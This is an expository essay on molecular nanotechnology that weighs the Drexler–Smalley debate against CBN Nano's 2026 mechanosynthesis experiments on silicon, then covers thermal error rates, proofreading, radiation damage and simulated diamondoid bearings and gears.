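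Adding atoms to a surface is harder than removing them, because the atoms being added, the load, have to come off the tool. As the tool approaches, the load bonds to the surface while still attached to the tool. As the tool retreats, it stretches both bonds, along with the bonds within the surface, until one breaks. If the bond between load and tool breaks, the load stays on the surface. If the bond between load and surface breaks, the load stays on the tool and the surface is unchanged. If bonds within the surface break, the tool pulls away a piece of the surface. Much of the design of a molecular tool is choosing which of these bonds will break.

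### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering the hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, did not believe this kind of chemistry could ever support an assembler. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he raised two objections to an assembler that holds atoms in tiny fingers. The first was that the fingers would be too fat. A reaction involves several atoms around the site, and he thought each would need a finger to control it, but the fingers are also made of atoms and would not all fit in the space. The second was that the fingers would be too sticky, since an atom that had bonded to a finger might not come off where the builder wanted it.

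*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the four letters in which the two men then debated the matter. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would need no separate grip because their bonds already hold them in place. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers.

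Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes but argued that enzymes work in water, and that a builder that needs water cannot make anything that reacts with it. Biology makes wood and bone, but it has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel, copper or aluminium. If Drexler meant something that was as selective as an enzyme but worked without water, Smalley asked him to explain its chemistry.

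Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring the reactants together, an approach he called machine-phase chemistry. This prevents most side reactions, because molecules that never meet can't react. Other groups of atoms, fixed beside the reactive ones, can imitate a solvent or a catalyst. For well-chosen reactants, he expected a million steps a second, with the reliability of a computer's switches. If a step gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the reactants or their positions, or choose something else to build.

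In his last letter Smalley mostly dropped the argument about fingers and made a better one. He granted that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. All the atoms near the site move during a reaction, so its path runs through a space of many dimensions, while a robot arm controls only a few. He compared the attempt to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He had never seen a convincing reason to think that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He thought that the work needed something very like an enzyme, and therefore a liquid for it to work in. He also told Drexler that failing to provide a working strategy amounted to agreeing that the idea could not work, which plainly doesn't follow.

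The objection about fingers applied to a machine that Drexler had not proposed. The objection about the short list was serious, and letters could not settle it because neither man could point to a molecular tool that had done the job or failed at it. Drexler relied on calculations, and Smalley on a chemist's experience of how reactions go wrong. Drexler's advice to pick another target is also a concession, because every target that a designer has to give up makes the factory less general. The letters contain no estimate of how many such targets there would be.

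### Nine tools on paper and an experiment at Nottingham

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle tried to list the tools and reactions for building diamond and graphene, which is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. They spent three years on the calculations and finished in September 2007, according to *What is a Nanofactory?*, a page from the Nanofactory Collaboration, the research network they started. Their 2008 paper describes nine molecular tools and 65 reaction sequences. For each step they used density functional theory, which estimates the energy of a group of atoms from how their electrons are spread out, and compared the intended reaction with the side reactions they considered plausible.

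The set is also meant to be self-sufficient, so it includes reactions for making all nine tools and for recharging them after use. A factory would have to make the tools itself to build a copy of itself, and if it could not recharge them, it would need a new one from outside for every operation.

If the calculations are right, Smalley's list is long enough to make diamond. But each calculation starts with the right tool, in the right state, already at the right place on a perfect surface. As the last section showed, experimenters have the most trouble getting a scanning probe into that state and position.

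Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the experimental work. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, his funding was 3 million dollars, and a British research council supported the work for five years from October 2008. The plan was to use new scanning-probe equipment to make the first of the tools by some of the proposed reactions. The project appears to have produced neither the tools nor any diamond. In 2012, Moriarty's group published a paper on how the state of the tip affects force-microscope images of silicon, so it was still working on the problem of the unknown tip. The university's 2026 review of its force microscopy, which includes the mangled tip and the unplanned clumps of copper, describes a technique that is still a long way from building to a design.

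A failure of this kind gives little information about the reactions themselves, because an experimenter who can't make the tool never finds out whether it would have worked.

### Putting the tools on the sample

CBN Nano Technologies grew out of the same group of people. It began as Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a notice on Somewhereville, the blog of one of CBN Nano's scientists. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote all three papers that report CBN Nano's mechanosynthesis, and the Canadian government paid part of the cost.

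Researchers had added and removed single atoms by mechanical force before 2026. In 2003 Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used the tip of a force microscope to push single silicon atoms out of a surface and fill the holes again, with no voltage applied. In 2017 Taleana Huff, now one of CBN's authors, and her colleagues used a tip to bond single hydrogen atoms to silicon by mechanical contact. The notice's description of the 2026 results as the first instances of mechanosynthesis, whether by adding or removing atoms, is therefore true only in a narrow sense. CBN contributed a tool whose structure chemists had chosen in advance, and enough identical copies of it to collect statistics.

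CBN's inverted-mode STM has a flat probe, and the sharp objects are molecules that stand on the sample. To make the probe, Barrera and colleagues etch a pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall out of silicon and heat it to 1,200 °C for five minutes. The heat blunts the point and leaves a clean, flat terrace of crystal, tens of nanometres across, where the building takes place. If an experiment spoils the terrace, reheating restores it, and this can be done at least a dozen times per probe. The team had also tried to make flat silicon probes by the usual method of pressing the tip into the surface and applying voltage, which took from a few hours to a month.

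The tool is a molecule with three legs, a rigid cage and a head. The legs bond to the silicon sample. The cage has the shape of adamantane, the smallest cage in diamond's structure, but with a germanium atom in place of the top carbon. The head is a pair of carbon atoms attached to the germanium and pointing up at the probe, with an iodine cap that stops it reacting too early. The team deposits the molecules sparsely as a vapour. They land at random, some the wrong way up, but upright ones are easy to recognise because, when the flat probe passes over one, current flows through the molecule and the instrument records an image of the probe's own surface. Each upright molecule images the same terrace on the probe separately, so moving to another molecule in effect changes the tip.

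To remove a hydrogen atom, the operator first picks a molecule and raises the voltage to about 4 volts, which knocks off the iodine and exposes the reactive carbon. The recorded height jumps by about 0.2 nanometres. Ultraviolet light, which is known to break carbon-iodine bonds, produces the same jump, which is good evidence that the iodine comes off. The operator then lines up the carbon with one hydrogen atom on the probe, sets the voltage to zero, brings the two sides 0.2 nanometres closer, pulls them apart and takes another image. If nothing has changed, the next approach goes 0.05 nanometres deeper. In the example Barrera and colleagues illustrate, the hydrogen came off at 0.35 nanometres. They then moved to a fresh molecule, and the image there showed a new dangling bond at the chosen spot.

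The team removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, but its supplement reports that in only 20 of those was it the atom the team had aimed at. In the other trial, the molecule broke between approaches, and the next push stripped hydrogen from a large area. When the team then tried to remove a second atom across from the first, all 24 attempts removed one hydrogen, and 21 removed the right one. At those rates, a pair of dangling bonds would come out as planned on the first try about 63 per cent of the time. In these early tests, removing a single atom was more reliable than hitting the intended one, though an operator can sometimes use the voltage to move a misplaced dangling bond to the neighbouring site.

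### Adding carbon to silicon

Five months later the company reported additions in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). The team used the same molecule but prepared the site differently. The silicon atoms on this surface lie in rows with troughs between them. The team used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough, which left two dangling bonds facing each other. Only the transfer that followed was purely mechanical.

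With the iodine gone and the voltage at zero, the operator brings the tool up under the middle of the pair. According to the team's simulation, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the tool retreats, the bond between the inner carbon and the germanium breaks, and for a moment the two carbon atoms stand upright on the silicon. They then tip over and bond to the other silicon atom, bridging the trough. The experiment took place at 4 kelvin.

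Cowie and colleagues repeated this with a fresh molecule each time, placing nine of these two-carbon units in the shape of an X. They saw no change in the units over days to weeks of further imaging. They also added a second pair of carbon atoms to a pair already in place, which made a chain of four carbon atoms across the trough. Nobody had reported this structure before. The table shows the longest sequence for which they give statistics, which ends with two four-carbon chains side by side.

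| What the tool adds | Successful attempts | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| A pair of carbon atoms on two dangling bonds | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| A second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Two more carbon atoms on one pair | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Two more carbon atoms on the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The four yields multiply to about 70 per cent, which is the chance of completing the whole sequence without a mistake if the steps are independent and the dangling bonds are already in place. That is a good figure for eight atoms, but at similar yields a machine part that needed thousands of such steps would almost certainly contain mistakes unless the builder could find and repair them along the way.

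In nine of the 24 failures, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site and left its carbon where it was. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool may have bent sideways, that the hydrogen may have tunnelled across, or that the aim was slightly off. The last step was the least reliable and had a distinct failure that happened more than once. They think the incoming carbon may attach to the neighbouring four-carbon chain, or attach correctly and then react with that chain. Both explanations involve crowding, which could also make dense structures hard to build.

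No one could have predicted from the calculated bond strengths alone that this tool would work. The carbon stays on the silicon only if its bond to germanium breaks before its bond to silicon. Calculations on small stand-in molecules gave 5.200 eV for the germanium bond and 5.139 eV for the silicon bond, a near tie that slightly favours the carbon staying on the germanium. In the laboratory, the germanium bond broke nearly every time. The team's fuller simulation, which followed the tool and the surface through the whole movement, also ended with the carbon on the silicon.

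### The same tool on bare silicon

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tested this molecule on silicon with no hydrogen on it. They aimed at the centre of a silicon pair and moved the tool straight in and straight out. The molecule left its carbon on the surface in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent. Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The carbon that did transfer could settle in any of three arrangements. With these odds, the team could aim for a specific structure only if it took about five operations or fewer.

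On the hydrogen-covered surface, by contrast, the same tool making the same movement pulled out a silicon atom only about once in 351 attempts. Most of the difference came from how the site was prepared.

Blue and colleagues then designed a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the head more tightly (5.488 eV by their calculation, against 5.213 eV). This tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in all 100 at 77 kelvin, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can maintain. They credit the improvement to "the simple exchange of a single atom". But they had also shortened the molecule's legs, to give it fewer ways of attaching to the surface, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the one atom. Even with 163 successes and no failures, the true failure rate could be nearly 2 per cent.

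The researchers used this tool to remove about ten silicon atoms one at a time, cutting an L-shaped pit into the surface. Some operations dislodged a second silicon atom, which stayed on the surface as debris. The researchers could then pick it up with another molecule, a simple form of error correction.

### How much of Smalley's case survives

If the results are sound, Smalley was wrong that precise chemistry of this kind needs a liquid, since these reactions take place between solid surfaces in a vacuum, without anything like an enzyme. He was also wrong, at least for these reactions, that pushing two molecules together mostly gives the wrong product. Cowie and colleagues got the intended product in 327 of 351 attempts. Once they had lined up the tool, they moved it along only one axis, and they did not need extra "fingers" to hold the other atoms. The stickiness Smalley saw as a problem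 is what makes the tool work, and the chemist has to choose which bond breaks.

The experiments on bare silicon come much closer to what Drexler predicted. A simple push gave two quite different products in roughly equal numbers. CBN solved this problem as he had recommended, by changing the surface in one case and the reactant in the other.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on the papers, argues that the central question in 2003 was whether physics and chemistry permit reliable positional control of reactions outside water, and that CBN has begun to answer it. That is fair, but it leaves out Smalley's best point, which was about how many such reactions there are. These papers cover four: removing hydrogen from silicon, removing silicon from silicon, placing a pair of carbon atoms on silicon, and adding a pair of carbon atoms to carbon. All four happen on one face of one crystal.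 *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post on the same CBN scientist's blog, Somewhereville, announced an earlier paper on molecules that hold single carbon atoms, each with two hydrogen atoms, ready for transfer. That would be a smaller unit to build with, but the transfers in the three later papers involve only hydrogen, silicon and carbon pairs.

None of these structures is diamond. The longest structure CBN has built is a chain of four carbon atoms, each bonded to two neighbours instead of four as in diamond. The most diamond-like object in the experiment is the cage inside the tool, which chemists made in solution by ordinary methods. No one has used these tools to build a solid that extends in three dimensions. The carbon structures are one unit high, or two if the four-carbon chain counts as a second layer, and the L-shaped pit was made by removing material.

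Each transfer also uses up a tool molecule. The spent tool stays on the sample with a bare germanium atom, or with a hydrogen or silicon atom stuck to its head, and the operator moves on to another. These experiments don't use the recharging reactions that Freitas and Merkle worked out on paper. This hardly matters at laboratory scale, because the sample holds plenty of molecules. But each one weighs about 19 times as much as the two carbon atoms it delivers, so a gram of product would take about 19 grams of a custom-made chemical, and every molecule would still have to be found and lined up separately.

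The process is also slow. The main texts of the three papers give no time per operation, but the operator has to take a new image after every 0.05-nanometre step, and an STM image commonly takes minutes. Even one transfer a second would be only a millionth of the rate Drexler described to Smalley.

### Who has checked the results

All three papers are preprints from the company that hopes to sell the technology. Future Timeline (2026), a website about emerging technology, reported in June that the May paper had not been peer reviewed. Later that month, a CBN scientist gave a talk at a Canadian physics congress. The talk's abstract, *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026), refers to "recently published work", which may mean only the preprint. No journal version or outside replication had come to light by early October 2026.

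Blue and colleagues disclose that all of them work or have worked for CBN and that the company has filed patents. CBN treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, though other researchers may ask for more of it. An outsider therefore can't count the successes again or look at the images that the team classed as failures.

This matters more than it would for a direct measurement, because Cowie and colleagues identify each product from its appearance. Their case for the two-carbon unit is strong. The images match simulations, known surface defects look different, and the same structure appears when an electron beam or current breaks down acetylene on silicon, although that last comparison comes from unpublished work by their own company. The case for the four-carbon chain is weaker. The simulated image has a dark line that the real one lacks, which they attribute to limited resolution,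 and there is no earlier example to compare it with.

Other laboratories could test most of this. Barrera and colleagues published the recipe for the probe and the measurements that identify the molecule, and a patent describes how to synthesise the molecule. A group would need chemists who can make it and a low-temperature STM that can hold a silicon chip as its probe. Removing hydrogen would be the obvious first test, since dozens of groups can already recognise a dangling bond on silicon.

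## Thermal motion, misplaced atoms and the yield of long sequences

CBN carried out most of its operations at about 4 kelvin, where heat barely moves anything. The factories in *Nanosystems* would run at room temperature, where heat would constantly shake every arm, frame and tool. A shaking arm occasionally delivers its load to the wrong atom, and building an object from billions of atoms repeats that risk billions of times.

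### How far heat moves a part

An arm that holds a molecule in place behaves like a spring. If something pushes its tip a distance x off target, the arm stores an energy of

E = ½ kₛx²

where kₛ is the arm's stiffness. Heat pushes constantly and in random directions. At a steady temperature T, a spring holds ½kT of this energy on average, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Setting the two energies equal gives the average squared displacement, σ²:

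σ² = kT / kₛ

Drexler's doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which he later turned into *Nanosystems*, treated molecular arms as springs in this way. Suppose an arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre. At 300 kelvin, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so σ is about 0.02 nanometres, or an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.

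The arm spends most of its time about that close to its target, but a builder needs to know how often it strays much further. The chance of a displacement that takes energy E falls off as e^(−E/kT), the same factor that governs how often an atom crosses an energy barrier. Pushing this arm 0.125 nanometres off target, most of the way to the next carbon atom, takes about 19 kT, so the factor is about 6 in a billion. If the tip can wobble equally in both sideways directions, the factor is exactly the chance of finding it at least that far off target at a given moment.

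Doubling the stiffness narrows the typical wobble by only 30 per cent. But the chance of a 0.125-nanometre slip depends exponentially on stiffness, so it falls to about 4 in 10¹⁷, more than a hundred million times lower.

These figures aren't quite error rates, because a slip does no harm if nothing reactive lies where the tip has strayed, and a smaller slip may cause a mistake on a crowded surface.

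### Why the designs are stiff

An arm's stiffness depends on its material and its shape. The arm that Drexler designed for this work has about 4 million atoms in 49 parts, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, and is 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres wide. A solid diamond rod of that size, fixed at one end, has a stiffness of about 120 newtons per metre, and heat moves its tip by about 0.006 nanometres. Drexler's arm has joints, so it would be less stiff.

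Protein is roughly 300 times softer than diamond. A protein rod of the same size would have a stiffness of about 0.4 newtons per metre, and its tip would be more than 0.125 nanometres off target nearly half the time. Enzymes carry out precise chemistry despite their softness because they wrap around the reacting molecules instead of holding them at the end of a long arm.

The workpiece has to stay still as well. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* therefore includes the stiffness of everything in the loop that runs from the tool tip, through the arm and the frame, to the object under construction. Parts connected in series add their flexibility, so an arm and a frame with stiffnesses of 20 newtons per metre each have a combined stiffness of only 10. If the arm stands on the assembler's outer wall, the wall's stiffness matters too. The stiffness of a flat wall rises with the cube of its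 thickness, so doubling the thickness makes it eight times as stiff.

A designer who wants smaller and faster arms has to give up some accuracy, because an arm of half the length and half the width is half as stiff. At a stiffness of 5 newtons per metre, the chance of a 0.125-nanometre slip is already about 8 in 100,000.

Cooling has the same effect as stiffening, because only the ratio of stiffness to temperature appears in the exponent. The arm that slips 6 times in a billion at room temperature would slip about once in 10³² at 77 kelvin. But even an ideal refrigerator uses about 3 joules of work to remove a joule of heat at 77 kelvin, and about 74 joules at 4 kelvin.

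Cooling also doesn't prevent errors that have causes other than heat. CBN's tool still failed to add its carbon pair about 7 per cent of the time at 4 kelvin, where random thermal displacements are far too small to explain the failures. Further cooling probably wouldn't reduce them, but better aim or a different tool might.

### Where quantum mechanics matters

Parts would keep moving even at absolute zero, because quantum mechanics does not allow an object to have an exact position and no motion. For a spring, this leftover spread is

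σ² = ħ / (2√(kₛm))

where m is the moving mass and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The quantum spread shrinks as the mass grows, while the thermal spread doesn't depend on mass at all. An arm with 10 million carbon atoms and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has a quantum spread of about 0.0002 nanometres, a hundredth of what heat causes at room temperature. AccessScience, a McGraw Hill reference work, likewise calls thermal vibration overwhelmingly more important for nanomechanical parts at room temperature.

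For one atom vibrating in a stiff bond, the quantum spread is often larger than the thermal spread. But both are then less than a hundredth of a nanometre, too small to put the atom in the wrong place.

Hydrogen is the main exception, because it is light enough to tunnel. For an energy barrier 0.5 eV high and 0.05 nanometres wide, the formula that describes electrons crossing the gap in an STM gives a hydrogen atom about 2 chances in 10 million of getting through on each attempt. A carbon atom, 12 times heavier, has about 5 chances in 10²⁴. At ten trillion attempts a second, the hydrogen crosses about 2 million times a second and the carbon about once in 600 years. Cooling doesn't stop tunnelling, which needs no heat, and tunnelling may explain some of CBN's failures at 4 kelvin. A designer has to keep hydrogen away from sites that would bind it more tightly, or widen the barriers between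 them.

### Whether the second law forbids perfect objects

The second law of thermodynamics allows a factory to put atoms in order as long as it releases enough heat to raise the entropy, or disorder, of its surroundings by at least as much as the entropy of the atoms falls. A refrigerator does the same when it freezes water. People sometimes object that the law rules out atomically perfect objects, but it only prevents total entropy from falling in an isolated system, and a factory is not isolated.

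The second law of thermodynamics sets only a low minimum on the energy needed to put atoms in their places. Forcing an atom into one site out of ten equally likely ones takes at least kT × ln 10 of energy. For a gram of carbon this comes to about 480 joules, enough to warm a cup of water by half a degree. Real machines would use far more, but for other reasons.

At equilibrium, a strong solid at room temperature would have few defects. The fraction of empty sites in a crystal is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is now the energy needed to create an empty site. If E were 1 eV, a gram of the material would contain about 800,000 empty sites. In diamond E is at least 6 eV, which gives fewer than one empty site in 10¹⁰⁰, so a diamond of any size would have none. Real diamonds have plenty of defects because atoms attached in the wrong places as the crystal grew and then could not move. Better manufacturing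 could in principle prevent these defects.

Many designed objects, however, would not be at equilibrium. Their atoms could release energy by rearranging, and only energy barriers would stop them. If every atom in a gram of carbon sat behind a 2 eV barrier, heat would push more than 100 atoms over their barriers every second at room temperature. With 3 eV barriers, one atom would cross about every 16 million years. The weakest bonds in a design therefore largely determine how long it survives heat.

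### How errors multiply

If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance that all N steps succeed is

Y = p^N

If errors are independent, the chance that all N steps succeed is (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the error rate per step. When ε is small, this is close to e^(−Nε). A sequence of a hundred steps that each succeed 93 per cent of the time, about the yield of CBN's basic carbon addition, would be flawless less than 0.1 per cent of the time. A structure of a billion atoms, placed with an average of one error per billion, would be flawless about 37 per cent of the time.

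The table applies the formula to a range of error rates. The last column assumes that a machine builds Drexler's 4-million-atom arm with one step per atom and never corrects a mistake.

| Error rate per step | Steps after which half the products are flawless | Flawless copies of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 100 (CBN's basic carbon addition) | About 10 | None |
| 1 in a million | About 690,000 | 2% |
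| 1 in a billion | About 690 million | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ (Drexler's calculation) | About 7 × 10¹⁴ | All but 4 in a billion |

The figure of one in 10¹⁵ comes from *Nanosystems*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports it as Drexler's calculation of how often his arm, aiming a molecular fragment at one end of a carbon–carbon double bond, would make it react with the other end, about 0.13 nanometres away. By the thermal formula, an arm needs a stiffness of only about 18 newtons per metre to keep slips of 0.125 nanometres that rare at room temperature, which is an ordinary stiffness for a diamond part.

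The calculation of thermal wobble covers only errors in the tool's position. A perfectly positioned tool can still be damaged, carry the wrong load or pull an atom out of the surface, as CBN's first tool often did on bare silicon. The calculation doesn't show that these failures are rare, and they seem to have caused most of the problems in experiments so far.

The figure is also a prediction that nobody can yet check by experiment. To be 95 per cent sure that a process fails less than once in 10¹⁵ steps, an experimenter would have to see about 3 × 10¹⁵ successes in a row. At one step a minute, that would take nearly 6 billion years. Even one of Drexler's proposed arms, at a million steps a second, would need 95 years, so a useful test would require thousands of arms working at once.

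Large products would contain errors even if the prediction were right. At one error in 10¹⁵, a kilogram of carbon would contain about 50 billion. These may not matter in a beam or a casing, but they do in the small working parts, and the factory has to find the defective parts before it uses them.

### Inspection, repair and spares

The simplest way to limit errors is to check the result of every step, as the computer did when Kalff and colleagues moved gaps in their chlorine layer. Suppose a step fails 7 per cent of the time, an inspection misses one failure in a thousand, and the machine can undo any failure it finds. A hundred steps then come out flawless about 99 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 per cent without inspection and repair. The machine needs only about 8 per cent more attempts, but it also has to make more than a hundred inspections. With a scanning probe,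 these take much longer than the chemistry. The machine also needs a way to undo each kind of failure. Replacing a lost hydrogen atom may be easy, but removing a carbon pair that has bonded in the wrong place needs another tool.

Testing finished blocks takes less effort. If an object needs a million steps, each with an error rate of one in 10,000, the chance of building it flawlessly in one go is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If the factory instead makes blocks of a thousand steps each, about 90 per cent of them are good. It can make about 1,105 blocks, throw away the 105 or so that fail a test, and join the other thousand. The object can then be built with about a tenth of the material wasted, provided that the test is reliable and the joining works.

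Spares protect the factory itself. If each of two identical arms has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Spares add mass, and the factory needs some way of switching from one arm to the other. The benefit shrinks if the same design flaw or bad batch of raw material can disable both arms.

All these methods depend on detecting the failure. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, argues that Drexler overlooks this problem in the book, a criticism he credits to Yudkowsky. In his reading, Drexler assumes that a fault at this scale quickly stops a device, which makes it easy to detect. A slower fault might leave an arm running but producing bad parts. If those parts went into other machines, the damage could spread widely before testing revealed it. Rintamaki suggests spare parts, built-in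 sensors and long trials. He thinks Drexler's designs already have plenty of spares, so the larger gap is in monitoring.

### Proofreading in living cells

Cells face a harder version of this problem, because right and wrong building blocks often differ only slightly in how tightly they bind. If binding alone decided which block went in, and the process reached equilibrium, the ratio of wrong blocks to right ones would be

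e^(−Δ/kT)

where Δ is the energy difference between the two matches, as *Stochastic thermodynamics for biological functions* explains. *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Biochemical Systems and Its Application*, a review, puts the resulting error rate for copying DNA at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The actual rate in eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, is about one in a billion.

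Hopfield (1974), in *Kinetic Proofreading*, showed how cells could select the right building blocks more accurately than binding energy alone allows. A candidate block first binds and may fall off. If it stays, a reaction that uses fuel moves it into a second state, where it has another chance to fall off before it joins the product. Wrong blocks fall off more readily both times. If the first check lets through one wrong block in 100, the two checks together can let through as few as one in 10,000.

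Without the fuel, the middle reaction would run backwards as easily as forwards, and wrong blocks could enter the second state without passing the first check. The system would then settle back to the equilibrium ratio.

Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues (1976), in *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle*, measured how much ATP, the cell's main fuel, an enzyme uses to distinguish between two similar amino acids. The enzyme attaches isoleucine to the RNA molecule that will carry it to the ribosome, and has to reject valine, which is almost the same shape. It used about 1.5 molecules of ATP for each isoleucine it attached, but about 270 for each valine it attached by mistake. Nearly all the valine fell off after the enzyme had already used ATP on it.

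Extra time and fuel don't always improve accuracy. *Identifying feasible operating regimes for early T-cell recognition* (2018) reports simulations of the proofreading that immune cells use to recognise foreign molecules. When molecules could bypass the early checks, errors rose sharply at very low speeds. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that designers have to trade speed, accuracy and energy use against each other only near the limits of what a system can do, and could otherwise improve one without worsening the others.

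*Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network* (2024) describes a form of proofreading that uses only strands of DNA, without an enzyme. A dry factory could apply the same principle mechanically by tugging on each arriving molecule hard enough to dislodge most wrong ones but usually not the right one. Each tug would take time and energy, and the machine would occasionally dislodge a correct molecule and have to replace it.

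### Radiation

Even an object built without flaws gets damaged over time. Rintamaki notes that *Nanosystems* covers damage from ultraviolet light, stray reactive molecules and ionising radiation. An opaque, sealed casing keeps out most of the ultraviolet light and reactive molecules, but not cosmic rays or the gamma rays that rocks and building materials give off.

Natural background radiation deposits about a thousandth of a joule in each kilogram of matter per year. If every 100 eV of this energy breaks one bond, a 10-million-atom arm would lose a bond about once every 80,000 years, while a gram of the same material would lose about 2,000 every second. That rate of breakage per unit of energy is plausible for many organic materials, though probably too pessimistic for solid diamond.

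The useful lifetime therefore depends on the size of the largest unit that one break can disable. If the unit is a single arm, a factory with 5 × 10¹⁵ arms loses about one in 80,000 of them each year and hardly slows down. If it is a block of a trillion atoms, the average block fails in under a year. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) treats reliability under radiation as one of the main design problems of a factory made of many small fabricators, along with supplying power and joining parts.

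Thick shielding stops most gamma rays but not the most penetrating cosmic rays, and some of the radiation comes from the product itself. In living things, about one carbon atom in a trillion is radioactive carbon-14. A gram of this carbon has about 14 decays a minute, each of which turns a carbon atom into nitrogen and sends an electron through the surrounding atoms. Carbon from oil or natural gas contains almost no carbon-14, because nearly all of it has decayed underground. To make parts last as long as possible, a builder would use fossil carbon and keep the factory deep underground.

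## From bonded atoms to working machine parts

A workshop that could make any chosen bond would still need something to hold its tools, move them and supply them with material. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler sketched a minimal assembler for making diamondoid parts. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the design has about 100 moving parts, about 20 million atoms and an inert internal space for the reactions. The X-shaped pattern that CBN built on silicon has 18 carbon atoms and no moving parts.

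Scanning probes move without joints by using crystals that stretch slightly under a voltage. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains why this design doesn't shrink well. If the crystal stretches by 1 per cent, a reach of 100 nanometres requires a crystal 10,000 nanometres long. A jointed arm with the same reach could be 200 or 300 nanometres long, but its joints would need bearings and something to drive them.

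### A bearing of 2,808 atoms

A sleeve bearing is a shaft that turns inside a close-fitting ring called a sleeve. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) describes one designed by Drexler and Merkle that has 2,808 atoms and is 4.8 nanometres in diameter. Its sliding surfaces are adapted from a face of a diamond crystal. Ridges on the shaft interlock with ridges on the sleeve, so the shaft strongly resists any push sideways or along its axis but turns easily.

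The bearing turns easily because the bumps that atoms form on its two surfaces don't line up. If the shaft and the sleeve had the same number of bumps, all the bumps on one would settle into the hollows of the other, and they would all have to climb out together. A smaller design by Drexler, with 206 atoms, avoids this. Its pattern of atoms repeats six times around the shaft and 14 times around the ring, so at any angle some bumps are climbing while others descend, and the forces nearly cancel. The shaft still passes through 42 very shallow energy dips per turn, since 42 is the smallest number that both 6 and 14 divide. Freitas puts the energy barrier to rotation in such bearings at around 0.001 kT, so thermal motion alone could turn the shaft.

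Bending a diamond-like sheet into a sleeve strains its bonds. The strain in the larger bearing is around 10 per cent, which stores about 0.24 eV per atom. Each atom in the best-known fullerene, a ball of 60 carbons, stores nearly twice as much, and that molecule is stable enough to keep in a jar. So the strain alone doesn't rule the bearing out. Freitas said it was still unclear how small such a bearing could be before it became unstable. No one had studied in detail whether a builder could push a finished shaft into its sleeve without damaging either, or would have to build both in place.

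William Goddard's group at Caltech simulated some of the more complicated parts in motion. The table shows what Freitas reported about these parts and a conveyor.

| Design | Atoms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary gear, which changes the speed of a rotating shaft | 3,557 | Ran stably at its design speed, but became unstable about 100 times faster |
| Redesigned planetary gear | 4,235 | More stable, but slipped too much at the highest speeds |
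| Pump for neon gas | 6,165 | Moved the neon, but its rotor deformed at low and high speeds |
| Conveyor belt with two rollers | About 2,500 | Nobody had simulated it running |

The first gear was designed to turn up to a billion times a second, a speed at which its surfaces slide past each other at less than 10 metres a second. In the simulation it started at room temperature, took a few turns to engage and then ran steadily at about 400 kelvin, or 127 °C. At 80 billion turns a second, its temperature swung by up to 450 degrees. Freitas blamed much of the wobble on the thin outer ring, which a real machine would fix inside a solid wall. This defence is reasonable because nobody needs to run the gear that fast.

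The pump did worse, taking about 80 eV to move one neon atom by one nanometre, which is enough energy to break some 20 carbon–carbon bonds. Yet five years later *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which Freitas co-wrote, cited NASA and Caltech simulations of gears and pumps as showing that the devices should work well even far above their design speeds. That claim does not fit what Freitas had reported about the pump in 1999.

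### Whether small parts keep their shape

In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, published on Soft Machines, the British physicist Richard Jones listed what he thought were the weakest points in Drexler's proposals and the research that would test each one. He suggested reading the list as a referee's report on a $50 million proposal. He would reject the proposal but grant $2 million for preliminary studies. One of the weak points was thermal wobble, for which Jones wanted simulations in which the mountings shook as well as the moving parts.

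His main chemical worry was that parts might not keep their designed shapes. Atoms at a bare surface have dangling bonds, so they often shift and bond to one another. The pairs of silicon atoms on CBN's crystals formed this way. Parts a few nanometres across are mostly surface, and Jones pointed out that some small diamond clusters are most stable with a coat of graphite-like carbon. Gear teeth that formed such a coat would no longer mesh.

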